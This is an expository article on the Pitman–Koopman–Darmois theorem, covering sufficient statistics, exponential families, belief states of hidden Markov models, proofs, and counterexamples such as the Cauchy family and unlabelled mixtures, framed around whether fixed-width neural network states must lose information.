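# The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem and what it implies for neural networks of fixed width

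## Sufficient statistics, exponential families and belief states

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem is a result in mathematical statistics named after three authors who published versions of it in 1935 and 1936. Under the theorem's regularity conditions, only exponential families of probability distributions allow a summary of fixed size to hold everything relevant in a growing sample. Many neural networks that read text or other sequences also compress what they have read into a fixed number of real numbers. The question is whether the theorem implies that this compression must lose information. Answering it requires terms from the theories of estimation and prediction.

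### Summaries that lose nothing

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, and toss it n times. If the tosses are independent, any particular record with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The order of the tosses does not appear in this expression. Two records with the same number of heads are equally probable whatever θ is, so the order cannot help anyone tell one bias from another. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible records but only eleven possible counts of heads, and for someone who wants to know θ the count is as good as the record. (Someone who doubts that the tosses are independent would want the order back. A summary is lossless only relative to a model.)

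Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, wrote that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". A statistic is any function of the observed data. By Fisher's criterion, a statistic is sufficient for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample can add information about that parameter.

That is a little informal, and later authors made it more precise. *Sufficiency* (Dudley, 2013), a set of MIT lecture notes, adopts a standard textbook's definition, in which a statistic T is sufficient if the distribution of the data, given the value of T, does not depend on θ. For the coin, once k is fixed, every arrangement of k heads among n tosses is equally likely, whatever the bias. So one could discard the record except for k, shuffle k heads and n − k tails at random, and get a simulated record exactly as informative about θ as the real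 one.

Checking this definition directly can be awkward, and in practice statisticians use a shortcut. Write p(x|θ) for the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) of the data x under θ. Read as a function of θ with x held fixed, it is the likelihood. The factorisation criterion is that T is sufficient exactly when

p(x|θ) = h(x) g(T(x), θ),

where h does not depend on θ. For the coin, h(x) = 1 and g is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Halmos and Savage (1949), in *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics*, gave the criterion its general form.

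The factorisation also shows why a sufficient statistic is enough for a Bayesian, who multiplies a prior distribution over θ by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one. The factor h(x) is the same for every value of θ, so the rescaling cancels it, as Dudley points out. Two samples with the same T therefore lead to the same posterior distribution, for any prior.

A sufficient statistic need not compress the data much, since the complete data are themselves a sufficient statistic. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, call a sufficient statistic minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. They also show how to construct one. Two samples x and y belong to the same group when their likelihoods are proportional, meaning that p(x|θ)/p(y|θ) is the same for all θ. Apart from technicalities about events of probability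 zero, the group label is a minimal sufficient statistic. It determines the likelihood function up to a constant factor and contains no other information. For example, if x is a single draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance, x is sufficient, but its sign carries no information about the variance, so the minimal statistic is |x|.

The size of the minimal sufficient statistic depends on the family of distributions. The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density with very heavy tails, 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), centred at θ. For n independent draws from it, lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Statistical Method in Economics* (2013) give the minimal sufficient statistic as the sorted list of all n values. This statistic discards only the order in which the values arrived, so it grows by one number with each observation. It can't be reduced further because the reciprocal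 of the likelihood is, up to a constant, a polynomial in θ with complex roots xⱼ ± i, where i is the imaginary unit. If two samples have proportional likelihoods, their polynomials have the same roots, so the samples contain the same values.

The dimension of a statistic is its number of real coordinates, provided the statistic is a continuous function of the data. Without continuity, this number would mean little, because one real number can encode two others by interleaving their decimal digits.

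### Exponential families

An exponential family is a set of distributions with densities of the form

h(x) exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)).

Here x is a single observation, T(x) is a list of k functions of it, and η(θ) is a list of k functions of the parameter. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A(θ) is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The form is restrictive because x and θ appear together only in the k products in the exponent. The factor h(x) depends only on x, and A(θ) depends only on θ.

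The coin fits this form. Score a toss as x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails. This is the Bernoulli distribution, and for θ strictly between 0 and 1 its probabilities are

θˣ(1 − θ)¹⁻ˣ = exp(x log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(1 − θ)).

So k = 1, T(x) = x, η(θ) is the logarithm of the odds, and A(θ) = −log(1 − θ).

For the normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ, expand the square in the exponent:

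−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) = (μ/σ²)x − (1/(2σ²))x² − μ²/(2σ²).

For the normal distribution, the sufficient statistic is T(x) = (x, x²) and the natural parameter is η = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)). The log-normalizer is A = μ²/(2σ²) + log(σ√(2π)), where the first term comes from expanding the square in the exponent and the second from the factor in front of the exponential.

The payoff comes with many observations. Densities of independent draws multiply, so their exponents add, and n draws have the joint density

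h(x₁)⋯h(xₙ) exp(η(θ)·[T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ)] − nA(θ)).

The sum of the T(xᵢ) is sufficient by the factorisation criterion, and it has k components however large n is. Dudley (2013) puts this property first in *Exponential families*. For the coin, the sum is the number of heads. For the normal distribution, it is two numbers, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares.

Which statistics are sufficient also depends on which parameters are unknown. If σ is known, the sum of the observations is sufficient for μ. If σ is unknown, the sample mean is still the best-fitting value of μ, but a confidence interval or posterior distribution for μ also requires the sum of squares.

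An observer can also update these sums one observation at a time, which matters for any problem involving sequences. After seeing x, the observer adds T(x) to the running total and forgets x. An observer who doesn't otherwise know n must also keep one extra number, the count of observations. With a Cauchy sample, the observer cannot discard observations this way without losing information about the parameter.

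### From estimating a parameter to predicting a sequence

The number of tosses n and the number of heads k are enough to predict the next toss as well as to estimate the coin's bias. If every bias was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next toss is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the order of the earlier results.

In most sequences, such as text, each element depends on those before it, and there may be no single parameter that governs the whole sequence. The aim is then to predict the future from the past, and the counterpart of a sufficient statistic is a predictively sufficient summary, which is one that nothing else in the past can improve on for predicting the future.

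The smallest such summary is built much like the grouping of samples by likelihood. Two pasts belong to the same class when they give the same probability distribution over the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these classes causal states; they are also called predictive states. They proved that the class predicts futures of every length as well as the complete past does, and that any equally good summary determines the class, again except for pasts of probability zero. In estimation terms, the predictive state is a minimal sufficient statistic, with the future in place of θ.

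The predictive state can also be updated as each symbol arrives, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The definition doesn't limit the number of predictive states a process can have. Shalizi and Crutchfield allow for finitely many, countably infinitely many, a continuum, or a Cantor set, which is a fractal set of points.

The definition has to specify the "whole future" because two different predictive states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol, as Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) observe in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. An observer who merged two such states would predict the next symbol just as well but later symbols worse.

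### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process whose symbols come from an unobserved state that moves at random among finitely many values. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Zero-One-Random, which has three hidden states. From S₀ the process emits 0 and moves to S₁. From S₁ it emits 1 and moves to S_R. From S_R it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. The output therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit.

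Generating this sequence is easy. Predicting it takes some work for an observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle, even one who knows the rules perfectly, because the observer has to infer the current hidden state. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. Write it as a row of probabilities b. For each symbol x let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the joint probability that the process, now in state i, emits x and moves to state j. (The letter is conventional and has nothing to do with the statistic T.) After the observer sees x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

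b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator weighs every route by which the process could have emitted x. The denominator adds up those weights, which gives the probability of seeing x at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Before any observations, the belief is 1/3 for each state. Suppose the first symbol is 1. If it came from S₁, which has weight 1/3, the process is now in S_R. If it came from S_R, which has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, the process is now in S₀. Dividing by the total weight, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

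| Symbols seen | Belief in (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

The first row and the last two have the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after. An observer who stored only the odds for the next symbol could not tell these three situations apart, and would therefore predict the symbol after that less accurately.

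After at most three symbols the observer knows the hidden state for certain, and from then on the belief moves among the three certain beliefs. Including the earlier uncertain beliefs, the process has seven belief states. Each is a list of three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers determine it, and one can draw the seven as points in a triangle. With N hidden states the belief has N − 1 free coordinates, however long the past. Even so, some models with three hidden states have infinitely many belief states.

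In a hidden Markov model, a belief state is always sufficient for prediction, because the past affects the future only through the current hidden state. It need not be minimal, because if two hidden states behave identically, the belief state still includes how probability is divided between them, which does not affect any prediction.

A filter is a rule that updates the belief with each new observation. It is finite-dimensional if it needs only a fixed number of real coordinates, so the formula above gives a finite-dimensional filter for every hidden Markov model with known matrices. This restriction matters because an observer who doesn't know the matrices must estimate them from the sequence while also making predictions.

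### What a network carries forward

A network's width is the number of real numbers in the vector that a layer holds at one position in the sequence. The sequence is made of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. A recurrent network, or its modern relative the state-space model, reads the tokens in order and carries a recurrent state, which is a single vector or matrix of fixed size, from each token to the next. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has a vector of fixed width at every token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. This vector had 64 coordinates in the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on a process with three hidden states. Attention also reads the key–value cache, which stores vectors from all earlier positions and grows with the context.

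*Transformer-FSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing that cache, notes that a recurrent state of fixed size does not preserve separate, addressable representations of arbitrary earlier tokens. *Priming* (2026), which builds models that combine the two designs, describes the recurrent state as a "fading memory" that inherently loses information as the sequence grows. The state does lose information about the past, but so does a running count of heads, and nothing the count loses bears on the bias of the coin. For a network that has to predict, only the loss of information about the future matters. The question is whether a summary of fixed size can keep all the information the past carries about the future, and for which processes.

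## What the theorem says and why it is true

In the 1930s, statisticians showed that, under some smoothness conditions, a fixed-size summary of independent observations from one distribution can keep all the information about the distribution's unknown parameter if and only if the possible distributions form an exponential family.

### From Fisher to three separate papers

Fisher supplied most of the ideas behind the theorem. In 1922 he considered a problem of estimation completely solved once someone proves that a statistic contains all the relevant information in the sample. The natural next question was which distributions have such statistics, and Fisher came close to answering it in *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood* (1934). He used the fact that the likelihood depends on the sample only through the sufficient statistic, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the parameter,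 to work out what form the likelihood must have.

Accounts differ on how far Fisher got. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, a thesis that works through the original papers, finds that Fisher reached a likelihood of exponential form but attached no special importance to it and moved on. Dudley credits Fisher with stating outright that only an exponential family allows a sufficient statistic with fewer than n coordinates for n observations, even for a single value of n.

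Three people then published the result independently. Georges Darmois presented his version to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935. His note, less than two pages long, gives the exponential form for one parameter and for several, but it includes no proof and states no conditions on the functions involved. Führer found no clear derivation in Darmois's later work either.

Koopman (1936) gave a rigorous proof in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, which he submitted about three weeks before Darmois's presentation. He assumed that the density is never zero and is analytic in both the observation and the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. He also assumed that the statistics are continuous, that there are as many of them as parameters, and that there are more observations than parameters. He proved the exponential form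 only locally, in a neighbourhood of each point. He wrote out the argument only for two parameters and three observations, which he thought "sufficiently illustrative".

Edwin Pitman submitted *Sufficient Statistics and Intrinsic Accuracy* in June 1936, and it appeared that December. He started from Fisher information, the variance of the derivative of log p(x|θ) with respect to θ, which measures how well an observation distinguishes nearby values of θ. A sufficient statistic retains all the Fisher information in the sample, and Pitman derived the exponential form from that. Führer finds Pitman's argument much less formal than Koopman's, with few of the conditions written down. But unlike Koopman, Pitman allowed for a single parameter that requires several statistics.

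The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pitman, Edwin James George* gives Darmois priority over Pitman but describes Darmois's note as a mere statement of results. The theorem's name varies accordingly. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (Balsubramani, 2025) uses "Pitman-Koopman-Darmois", and *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem…* (Gayen and Kumar, 2022) puts Fisher's name first.

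### An exact statement

Balsubramani describes exponential families as exactly the distributions whose sufficient statistics do not grow in dimension with the amount of data. This summary is useful, but it omits the theorem's conditions and understates the result.

Koopman's definition of sufficiency is the most convenient here. A statistic T is sufficient if, whenever two samples have the same value of T, the difference between their log-likelihoods does not depend on θ. This is the factorisation criterion, except that it must hold for every sample, with no exceptions even on a set of samples with probability zero. Dudley calls this stricter version strong sufficiency and considers it a reasonable assumption when the densities are continuous.

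Now suppose that:

- x₁, …, xₙ are independent real observations, all with the same density p(x|θ), where θ is unknown.
- For every θ, the density is positive on the same open interval U and zero outside it.
- For every θ, the density has a continuous derivative with respect to x on U.
- T is a continuous function that turns a sample of n observations into k real numbers, with k less than n.
- T is sufficient for θ, in Koopman's sense.

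Then the densities form an exponential family with at most k components:

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(η₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + ηₖ(θ)Tₖ(x) − A(θ)).

These conditions require a k-dimensional sufficient statistic at only one sample size, not at every n. For example, if five observations can be reduced to four continuous coordinates without losing information about the parameter, the family is exponential, and a statistic of the same four-component form is sufficient for any number of observations.

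This version of the theorem puts no restriction on θ, which can be a number, a list of numbers or just a label. It is more general than the 1930s versions because, as *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out, Pitman and Koopman both worked with densities that are at least differentiable in x and in θ. The number k does not have to match the number of parameters.

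Dudley proves a somewhat more general version. For k = 1 the densities need only be continuous, and for larger k he allows them finitely many kinks. The observations can also be vectors from a connected open region. The condition is still that k is less than n, the number of observations, even though n vectors contain more than n real numbers. Dudley credits the version for real observations to Brown (1964), with earlier work by Dynkin (1951), and takes his proof from *Sufficient Data Reduction and Exponential Families* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen, 1968).

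Other versions of the theorem use different conditions. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, treats reductions of a sample to one real number and puts the smoothness condition on the statistic, whose rate of change must stay bounded near each point. Barankin and Maitra (1963), as described by Führer, let the independent observations have different distributions. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proved a counterpart for countable sets of outcomes, where a continuity condition excludes nothing. If every outcome has positive probability under every θ and the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of outcomes from which any two samples that differ in more than order are distinguished by every sufficient statistic.

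### The idea with two observations

The case n = 2 and k = 1 shows why the exponential form appears. Choose a reference value θ₀ and write

φ(x, θ) = log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ₀).

This is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a single observation x favours θ over θ₀. Since the observations are independent, the log-likelihood ratio for the whole sample is the sum φ(x₁, θ) + φ(x₂, θ).

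Each sample is a point (x₁, x₂) in a plane. If a single number T is sufficient, then the sum has to stay constant along every curve on which T is constant, and it has to do so for all θ at once. Suppose x₁ increases slightly. To keep the sum constant for a particular θ, x₂ has to change at the rate

−φ′(x₁, θ)/φ′(x₂, θ),

where φ′ is the derivative with respect to x. But a curve has only one slope at each point, so this rate must be the same for every θ. Now hold x₂ fixed and let x₁ vary. The derivatives φ′(x, θ) for different θ can only be multiples of a single function, say f′(x). Integrating gives φ(x, θ) = η(θ)f(x) + c(θ), and this is an exponential family with one component. (The argument assumes that the derivatives in the denominator are not zero, which the full proof avoids.) Pitman's reasoning was similar, with the derivative of log p(x|θ) in θ where φ stands here.

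For two normal observations with known variance, x₂ must fall by as much as x₁ rises to keep the evidence about the mean unchanged. This rate of −1 is the same for every θ, so the sum is sufficient. In the Cauchy family, the rate depends on θ. Suppose the sample is (1, 2) and we compare other values of θ with θ₀ = 0. As x₁ increases, x₂ must rise five times as fast to preserve the evidence for θ = 1, but fall two and a half times as fast to preserve the evidence for θ = 2. Because these rates differ, no curve through (1, 2) preserves the evidence for both values.

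### The proof

The general proof follows the same plan with k + 1 observations. Suppose T is a sufficient statistic as in the statement above. By Koopman's definition, T determines the sum φ(x₁, θ) + … + φ(xₙ, θ) for every θ.

We can assume that n = k + 1. If there are more observations, we can fix the extra ones at any values in U. T is then a continuous function of the remaining k + 1 observations, and it still determines the sums over them, because the fixed observations only add constants. This is why a single sample size is enough.

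For each θ, φ(x, θ) is a function of x. A set of these functions is independent modulo constants if no linear combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is a constant function. The argument depends on how many of them can be independent in this sense.

Suppose the largest possible number is m, with m at most k, and let f₁, …, fₘ be an independent set of that size. Every other φ(x, θ) is then a combination of these m functions plus a constant:

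φ(x, θ) = c₁(θ)f₁(x) + … + cₘ(θ)fₘ(x) + c₀(θ).

Adding log p(x|θ₀) to both sides and exponentiating gives

p(x|θ) = p(x|θ₀) exp(c₁(θ)f₁(x) + … + cₘ(θ)fₘ(x) + c₀(θ)),

which is an exponential family with h(x) = p(x|θ₀) and A(θ) = −c₀(θ). So the theorem holds in this case, and it remains to show that k + 1 independent functions lead to a contradiction.

Assume there are k + 1 of them, f₁, …, fₖ₊₁. For each sample of k + 1 observations, let G be the list of k + 1 sums whose i-th entry is

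fᵢ(x₁) + … + fᵢ(xₖ₊₁).

G maps k + 1 numbers to k + 1 numbers. Its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, has fᵢ′(xⱼ) in row i and column j. Column j is therefore the vector v(x) = (f₁′(x), …, fₖ₊₁′(x)) evaluated at the observation xⱼ.

For some sample, this matrix has a non-zero determinant. To see this, suppose first that the vectors v(x), for all x in U, failed to span the whole (k + 1)-dimensional space. Some non-zero vector (a₁, …, aₖ₊₁) would then be perpendicular to all of them, so that a₁f₁′(x) + … + aₖ₊₁fₖ₊₁′(x) = 0 throughout U. Since U is an interval, a₁f₁ + … + aₖ₊₁fₖ₊₁ would be constant, and the functions would not be independent modulo constants. So the vectors do span the space. One can choose k + 1 points at which they form a basis, and those points are the sample required. (Dudley reaches the same conclusion by induction on the size of the determinant.)

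By the inverse function theorem, a map with continuous derivatives and a non-zero Jacobian determinant at a point is one-to-one near that point, so there is a small ball of samples in which no two have the same G.

But T determines G, so two samples in the ball with the same T would have the same G, and would therefore be the same sample. So T is also one-to-one on the ball. T is continuous and maps a ball in k + 1 dimensions into a space of k dimensions.

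No continuous map T from a ball in k + 1 dimensions into k dimensions is one-to-one. For k = 1, this can be seen by drawing a circle inside the disc. A continuous function that takes different values at two points of the circle takes every value in between at least twice, once on each of the two arcs joining them. For larger k, the proof uses Brouwer's theorem of invariance of domain, which states that a continuous one-to-one map from an open set of d-dimensional space into d-dimensional space has an open image. If T were one-to-one, adding a zero as an extra coordinate would give a continuous one-to-one map from the ball into k + 1 dimensions. Its image would lie in the subspace where the last coordinate is zero, which contains no nonempty open set of the larger space, and this would contradict Brouwer's theorem.

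We can check this with two draws, x₁ and x₂, from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The log-likelihood ratios are linear combinations of x and x² plus constants, so f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x². Then G = (x₁ + x₂, x₁² + x₂²), and its Jacobian determinant is 2(x₂ − x₁), which is zero only when x₁ = x₂. The sum and the sum of squares determine the two draws up to order, so no single continuous real-valued statistic can be sufficient for both parameters.

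Koopman's proof also relies on a Jacobian determinant. According to Führer, Koopman argued that the determinant of the log-likelihood ratios must be identically zero because there are too few continuous statistics, and he then integrated the resulting equation to obtain the exponential form. The modern proof counts independent functions instead of integrating that equation.

### The converse and the exact number of coordinates

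The converse has a short proof. In an exponential family, the k sums of T₁, …, Tₖ over the sample are sufficient by the factorisation criterion, so we only need to check that they are continuous functions of the sample. Once we remove redundant components, each Tⱼ is a combination of log-likelihood ratios and a constant, and the ratios are continuous because the densities are.

Dudley shows that after this removal the number of components does not depend on how one writes the family, and he calls this number the order. Under the stated conditions, the theorem and its converse together imply that the smallest continuous sufficient statistic for n observations has n coordinates if n is at most the order, and otherwise has as many coordinates as the order. The normal family with unknown mean and variance has order 2, so the statistic has one coordinate for a single observation and two for any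 larger sample.

If the family is not exponential, infinitely many of the functions φ(x, θ) are independent modulo constants. Summarizing a million observations without losing information then takes a million coordinates.

### The Cauchy family

The Cauchy family has a single unknown number θ, the centre of the density, and it meets all the conditions on densities. For n observations, the reciprocal of the likelihood is πⁿ times

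(1 + (x₁ − θ)²)(1 + (x₂ − θ)²)⋯(1 + (xₙ − θ)²).

The roots of this polynomial in θ, xⱼ ± i, give back the whole sample except for its order.

Small samples show what would go wrong with a shorter summary. The samples (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) all have mean zero. For a normal distribution with known variance, the likelihoods from all three are proportional, with a peak at zero. For the Cauchy family, the three polynomials are

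θ⁴ + 2θ² + 1, θ⁴ + 4 and θ⁴ − 16θ² + 100.

The likelihood is largest where the polynomial is smallest. It has a sharp peak at zero for (0, 0) and a much flatter one for (−1, 1). For (−3, 3) it has two peaks, at about −2.8 and 2.8, and the data are almost three times as probable with the centre at either peak as with the centre at zero. Cauchy observations often land far from the centre, so two widely separated observations suggest that one is close to the centre and the other is far from it. All three pairs have mean zero, so the mean does not show how far apart the observations are.

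This also gives a direct proof that no continuous statistic of fixed dimension is sufficient. The samples in increasing order, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, form an open region of n-dimensional space. Any sufficient statistic determines the likelihood up to a constant factor, and hence the sorted sample, so it is one-to-one on this region. If it is also continuous, it must have at least n coordinates, by invariance of domain.

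The Cauchy family is one of the Student distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. Gayen and Kumar discuss another, with three degrees of freedom and unknown centre and scale, and note that estimating these parameters by maximum likelihood requires the whole sample. They also consider a method that maximises a function other than the likelihood. Its estimates depend on the sample only through the sum and the sum of squares, and Gayen and Kumar propose calling that pair sufficient with respect to the method.

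This doesn't contradict the theorem. The two sums are a fixed-size summary that contains everything this method uses, but they lose some of the information in the sample. Samples with the same two sums can still have different likelihoods, and someone who applied Bayes' rule to the full samples would reach different conclusions from them.

### A mixture with an unknown weight

The second failure involves even less that is unknown. Let f and g be two different probability densities, both known completely, and suppose they are positive and have continuous derivatives on an interval. Each observation comes from f with probability w and from g with probability 1 − w, and only w, which lies between 0 and 1, is unknown. The density of one observation is

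wf(x) + (1 − w)g(x) = g(x)(1 + w(r(x) − 1)),

where r(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the density ratio. For n observations, the likelihood is g(x₁)⋯g(xₙ), which does not depend on w, times the polynomial

(1 + w(r(x₁) − 1))⋯(1 + w(r(xₙ) − 1)).

The constant term of this polynomial is 1, so two samples with proportional likelihoods have equal polynomials and therefore the same roots. An observation with r(x) different from 1 contributes the root 1/(1 − r(x)), which determines r(x). An observation with r(x) = 1 contributes no root and lowers the degree by one, so the number of such observations is n minus the degree. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the sorted list of all n density ratios.

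This list needs n coordinates. The ratio r cannot be constant, since f and g would then be the same density, so r is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing on some subinterval. For samples from that subinterval in increasing order, the density ratios determine the observations. Every sufficient statistic is therefore one-to-one on an open set of samples, and the argument for the Cauchy family applies unchanged.

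If f is normal with mean 1 and g is normal with mean −1, both with variance 1, the ratio is r(x) = exp(2x). The samples (−0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 2) have the same sum, but their polynomials are about 1 + 1.09w(1 − w) and 1 + 52.6w(1 − w), respectively. The sample (−2, 2) is about 14 times as probable with w = 1/2 as with w close to zero, because its two observations clearly belong to different components. For (−0.5, 0.5), the factor is only about 1.3.

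For each new observation, the statistician multiplies the stored polynomial by one more factor. This usually raises its degree by one and adds a coefficient to store, so the required memory grows with the number of observations. In an exponential family, the number of stored sums stays at k.

Führer notes that Fisher in 1922 implicitly assumed that a sufficient statistic has as many components as there are parameters. The mixture has one parameter, but its sufficient statistic needs n components. If each observation came with a label showing which density it was drawn from, the mixture would reduce to the coin example, with w as the coin's bias and the number of observations labelled f as a sufficient statistic. Without the labels, the statistician has to record how strongly each observation supports f over g.

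## The conditions the theorem needs, and what fails without them

For the Cauchy family and the unlabelled mixture, every lossless continuous summary is as long as the sample. This depends on the theorem's conditions. If the summary need not be continuous, a single number can encode any sample. If the range of possible observations varies with the parameter, some families that are not exponential have a one-number summary. If there are only finitely many parameter values or possible observations, the theorem is still true but excludes hardly anything, because nearly every such family is exponential.

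### Continuity

Two observations between 0 and 1, such as 0.314 and 0.271, can be combined into one number by alternating their digits, which gives 0.321741. Reading every other digit recovers each observation. Taking digits from n observations in rotation packs all n into one number in the same way. If the observations range over the whole real line, an increasing function can first map them into the interval from 0 to 1. (Some numbers have two decimal expansions, since 0.0999… equals 0.1000…, so we need a rule for choosing one.) The packed number determines the whole sample, so it is a one-dimensional sufficient statistic for every family of distributions, including the Cauchy family.

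The packed number is not a continuous function of the sample. If the second observation is fixed at 0.777…, the packed number jumps from about 0.4798 to about 0.5707 as the first reaches 0.5, because the first observation's digits change from 4999… to 5000…. Dudley does not regard this packing as a real reduction. It also saves no storage, because two ten-digit observations become one twenty-digit number. Packing is possible between Euclidean spaces of any dimensions, so without some regularity condition the dimension of a sufficient statistic has no meaning.

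Requiring the statistic to be continuous isn't quite enough. Dudley mentions a continuous function, constructed by Denny in 1964, that maps any fixed number of real numbers to one and is one-to-one except on a set of samples with zero volume. For any family with densities, those exceptional samples have probability zero. The textbook definition of sufficiency ignores such events, so by that definition Denny's function is a continuous, one-dimensional sufficient statistic for Cauchy samples of any size.

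The theorem still holds under Koopman's definition because that definition allows no exceptions. By invariance of domain, every ball of samples contains two different samples with the same value of Denny's function, and some of these pairs have likelihoods that are not proportional. The other remedy is to keep the textbook definition and restrict the statistic further. *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) states the theorem this way for a locally Lipschitz statistic, the bound on the rate of change that Hipp used. Such a function can't fold space as finely as Denny's does, and whole curves of samples typically share a value.

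The theorem also needs the statistic to have fewer than n coordinates, and discarding more than the order of the observations is not enough. Suppose the two densities f and g in the unlabelled mixture coincide on some interval. Every observation in that interval has density ratio 1, so the statistic need not record where in the interval it fell. The sorted list of ratios is continuous and discards more than the order, but it still needs n coordinates, and the family is still not exponential. *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* (Denny, 1969) proves that, for densities that are only Lipschitz, a continuous minimal sufficient statistic can discard more than the order without the family being exponential.

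### A range that depends on the parameter

Suppose each observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, so its density on that interval is 1/θ. The likelihood of n observations is 1/θⁿ if θ is at least as large as the largest observation, and zero otherwise, so the largest observation is sufficient. For example, the samples (2, 5, 3) and (5, 1, 4) support the same conclusions about θ. The maximum is continuous, has one coordinate at every sample size, and is easy to update by comparing each new observation with the current maximum.

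The uniform family is nevertheless not exponential. An exponential is never zero, so all members of an exponential family give positive density to the same observations. The theorem's proof fails at its first step here because it takes the logarithm of the density, which is undefined where the density is zero.

The maximum is also sufficient when the density is not flat. Suppose we cut off any fixed positive density h(x) on the positive numbers at an unknown θ and rescale what remains to integrate to one. The likelihood is then h(x₁)⋯h(xₙ) times a factor that depends only on θ and n if θ is at least the largest observation, and zero otherwise. If the lower end of the range is also unknown, the minimum and maximum together are sufficient.

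Harold Jeffreys stated the theorem without requiring a fixed range in *Theory of Probability*, a founding text of Bayesian statistics first published in 1939. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) point out this omission in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, and note that the uniform distribution, which Jeffreys discusses in the book, is a counterexample to his statement. Jeffreys mentions ranges that depend on the parameter, but Robert and colleagues find his conclusion about them unclear. Pitman had already noticed the problem in 1936. He showed that the theory of Fisher information on which he based his argument needs modification when the range depends on the parameter.

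A fixed range can also cause problems if it has a gap. In an example of Dudley's, every observation falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One unknown parameter sets the probability of the lower interval, and another sets how steeply the density rises within each interval. To estimate both from two observations, a statistician needs to know how many fell in the upper interval and the total distance of the observations from the left ends of their intervals. The sum of the observations gives both numbers. For example, 0.5 and 2.3 add up to 2.8. Any sum between 2 and 4 means that one observation fell in each interval, so the total distance is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8.

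The family in this example is exponential of order 2, but two observations reduce to one continuous coordinate, which the theorem would allow only for order 1. With more intervals, suitably spaced, the order can be arbitrarily high. With infinitely many, each with its own unknown probability, the family is not exponential at all. One continuous coordinate is enough in all these cases because the value of a continuous function can jump across the gaps between intervals.

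### Finitely many parameter values

Now suppose that θ can take only m values, θ₀, θ₁, …, θₘ₋₁, and that the density is positive under each of them. For j from 1 to m − 1, let

Lⱼ = log p(x₁|θⱼ)/p(x₁|θ₀) + … + log p(xₙ|θⱼ)/p(xₙ|θ₀).

This is the total evidence in the sample for θⱼ over θ₀. The likelihood of θⱼ is p(x|θ₀) exp(Lⱼ), where x is the whole sample, so by the factorisation criterion the m − 1 totals are sufficient. This holds for any distributions.

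In the Cauchy family, for example, suppose the centre is known to be 0, 1 or 2. The sample (1, 2) is five times as likely if the centre is 1 or 2 as it is if the centre is 0. The statistician can store the two log-likelihood ratios, both equal to log 5, and discard the observations. When another observation arrives, the statistician only has to add its two log-likelihood ratios to the stored values. The belief state of a hidden Markov model has a fixed number of coordinates for much the same reason, since there are finitely many hidden states.

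This doesn't violate the theorem, because a finite family is always exponential. T(x) is the list of m − 1 log-likelihood ratios for a single observation, and η(θⱼ) is a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, except that η(θ₀) is all zeros. In this case, the exponential form doesn't restrict the shape of the distributions.

Some finite families of m distributions need fewer than m − 1 totals. For normal distributions with known variance, one sum is enough however many means are candidates. The Cauchy family needs all m − 1, because its log-likelihood ratios for different centres are linearly independent modulo constants. With a million candidate centres, the summary needs 999,999 coordinates, so it is shorter than the sample only when there are at least a million observations. If there are infinitely many candidate centres, even just the whole numbers, the number of coordinates needed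 has no upper limit.

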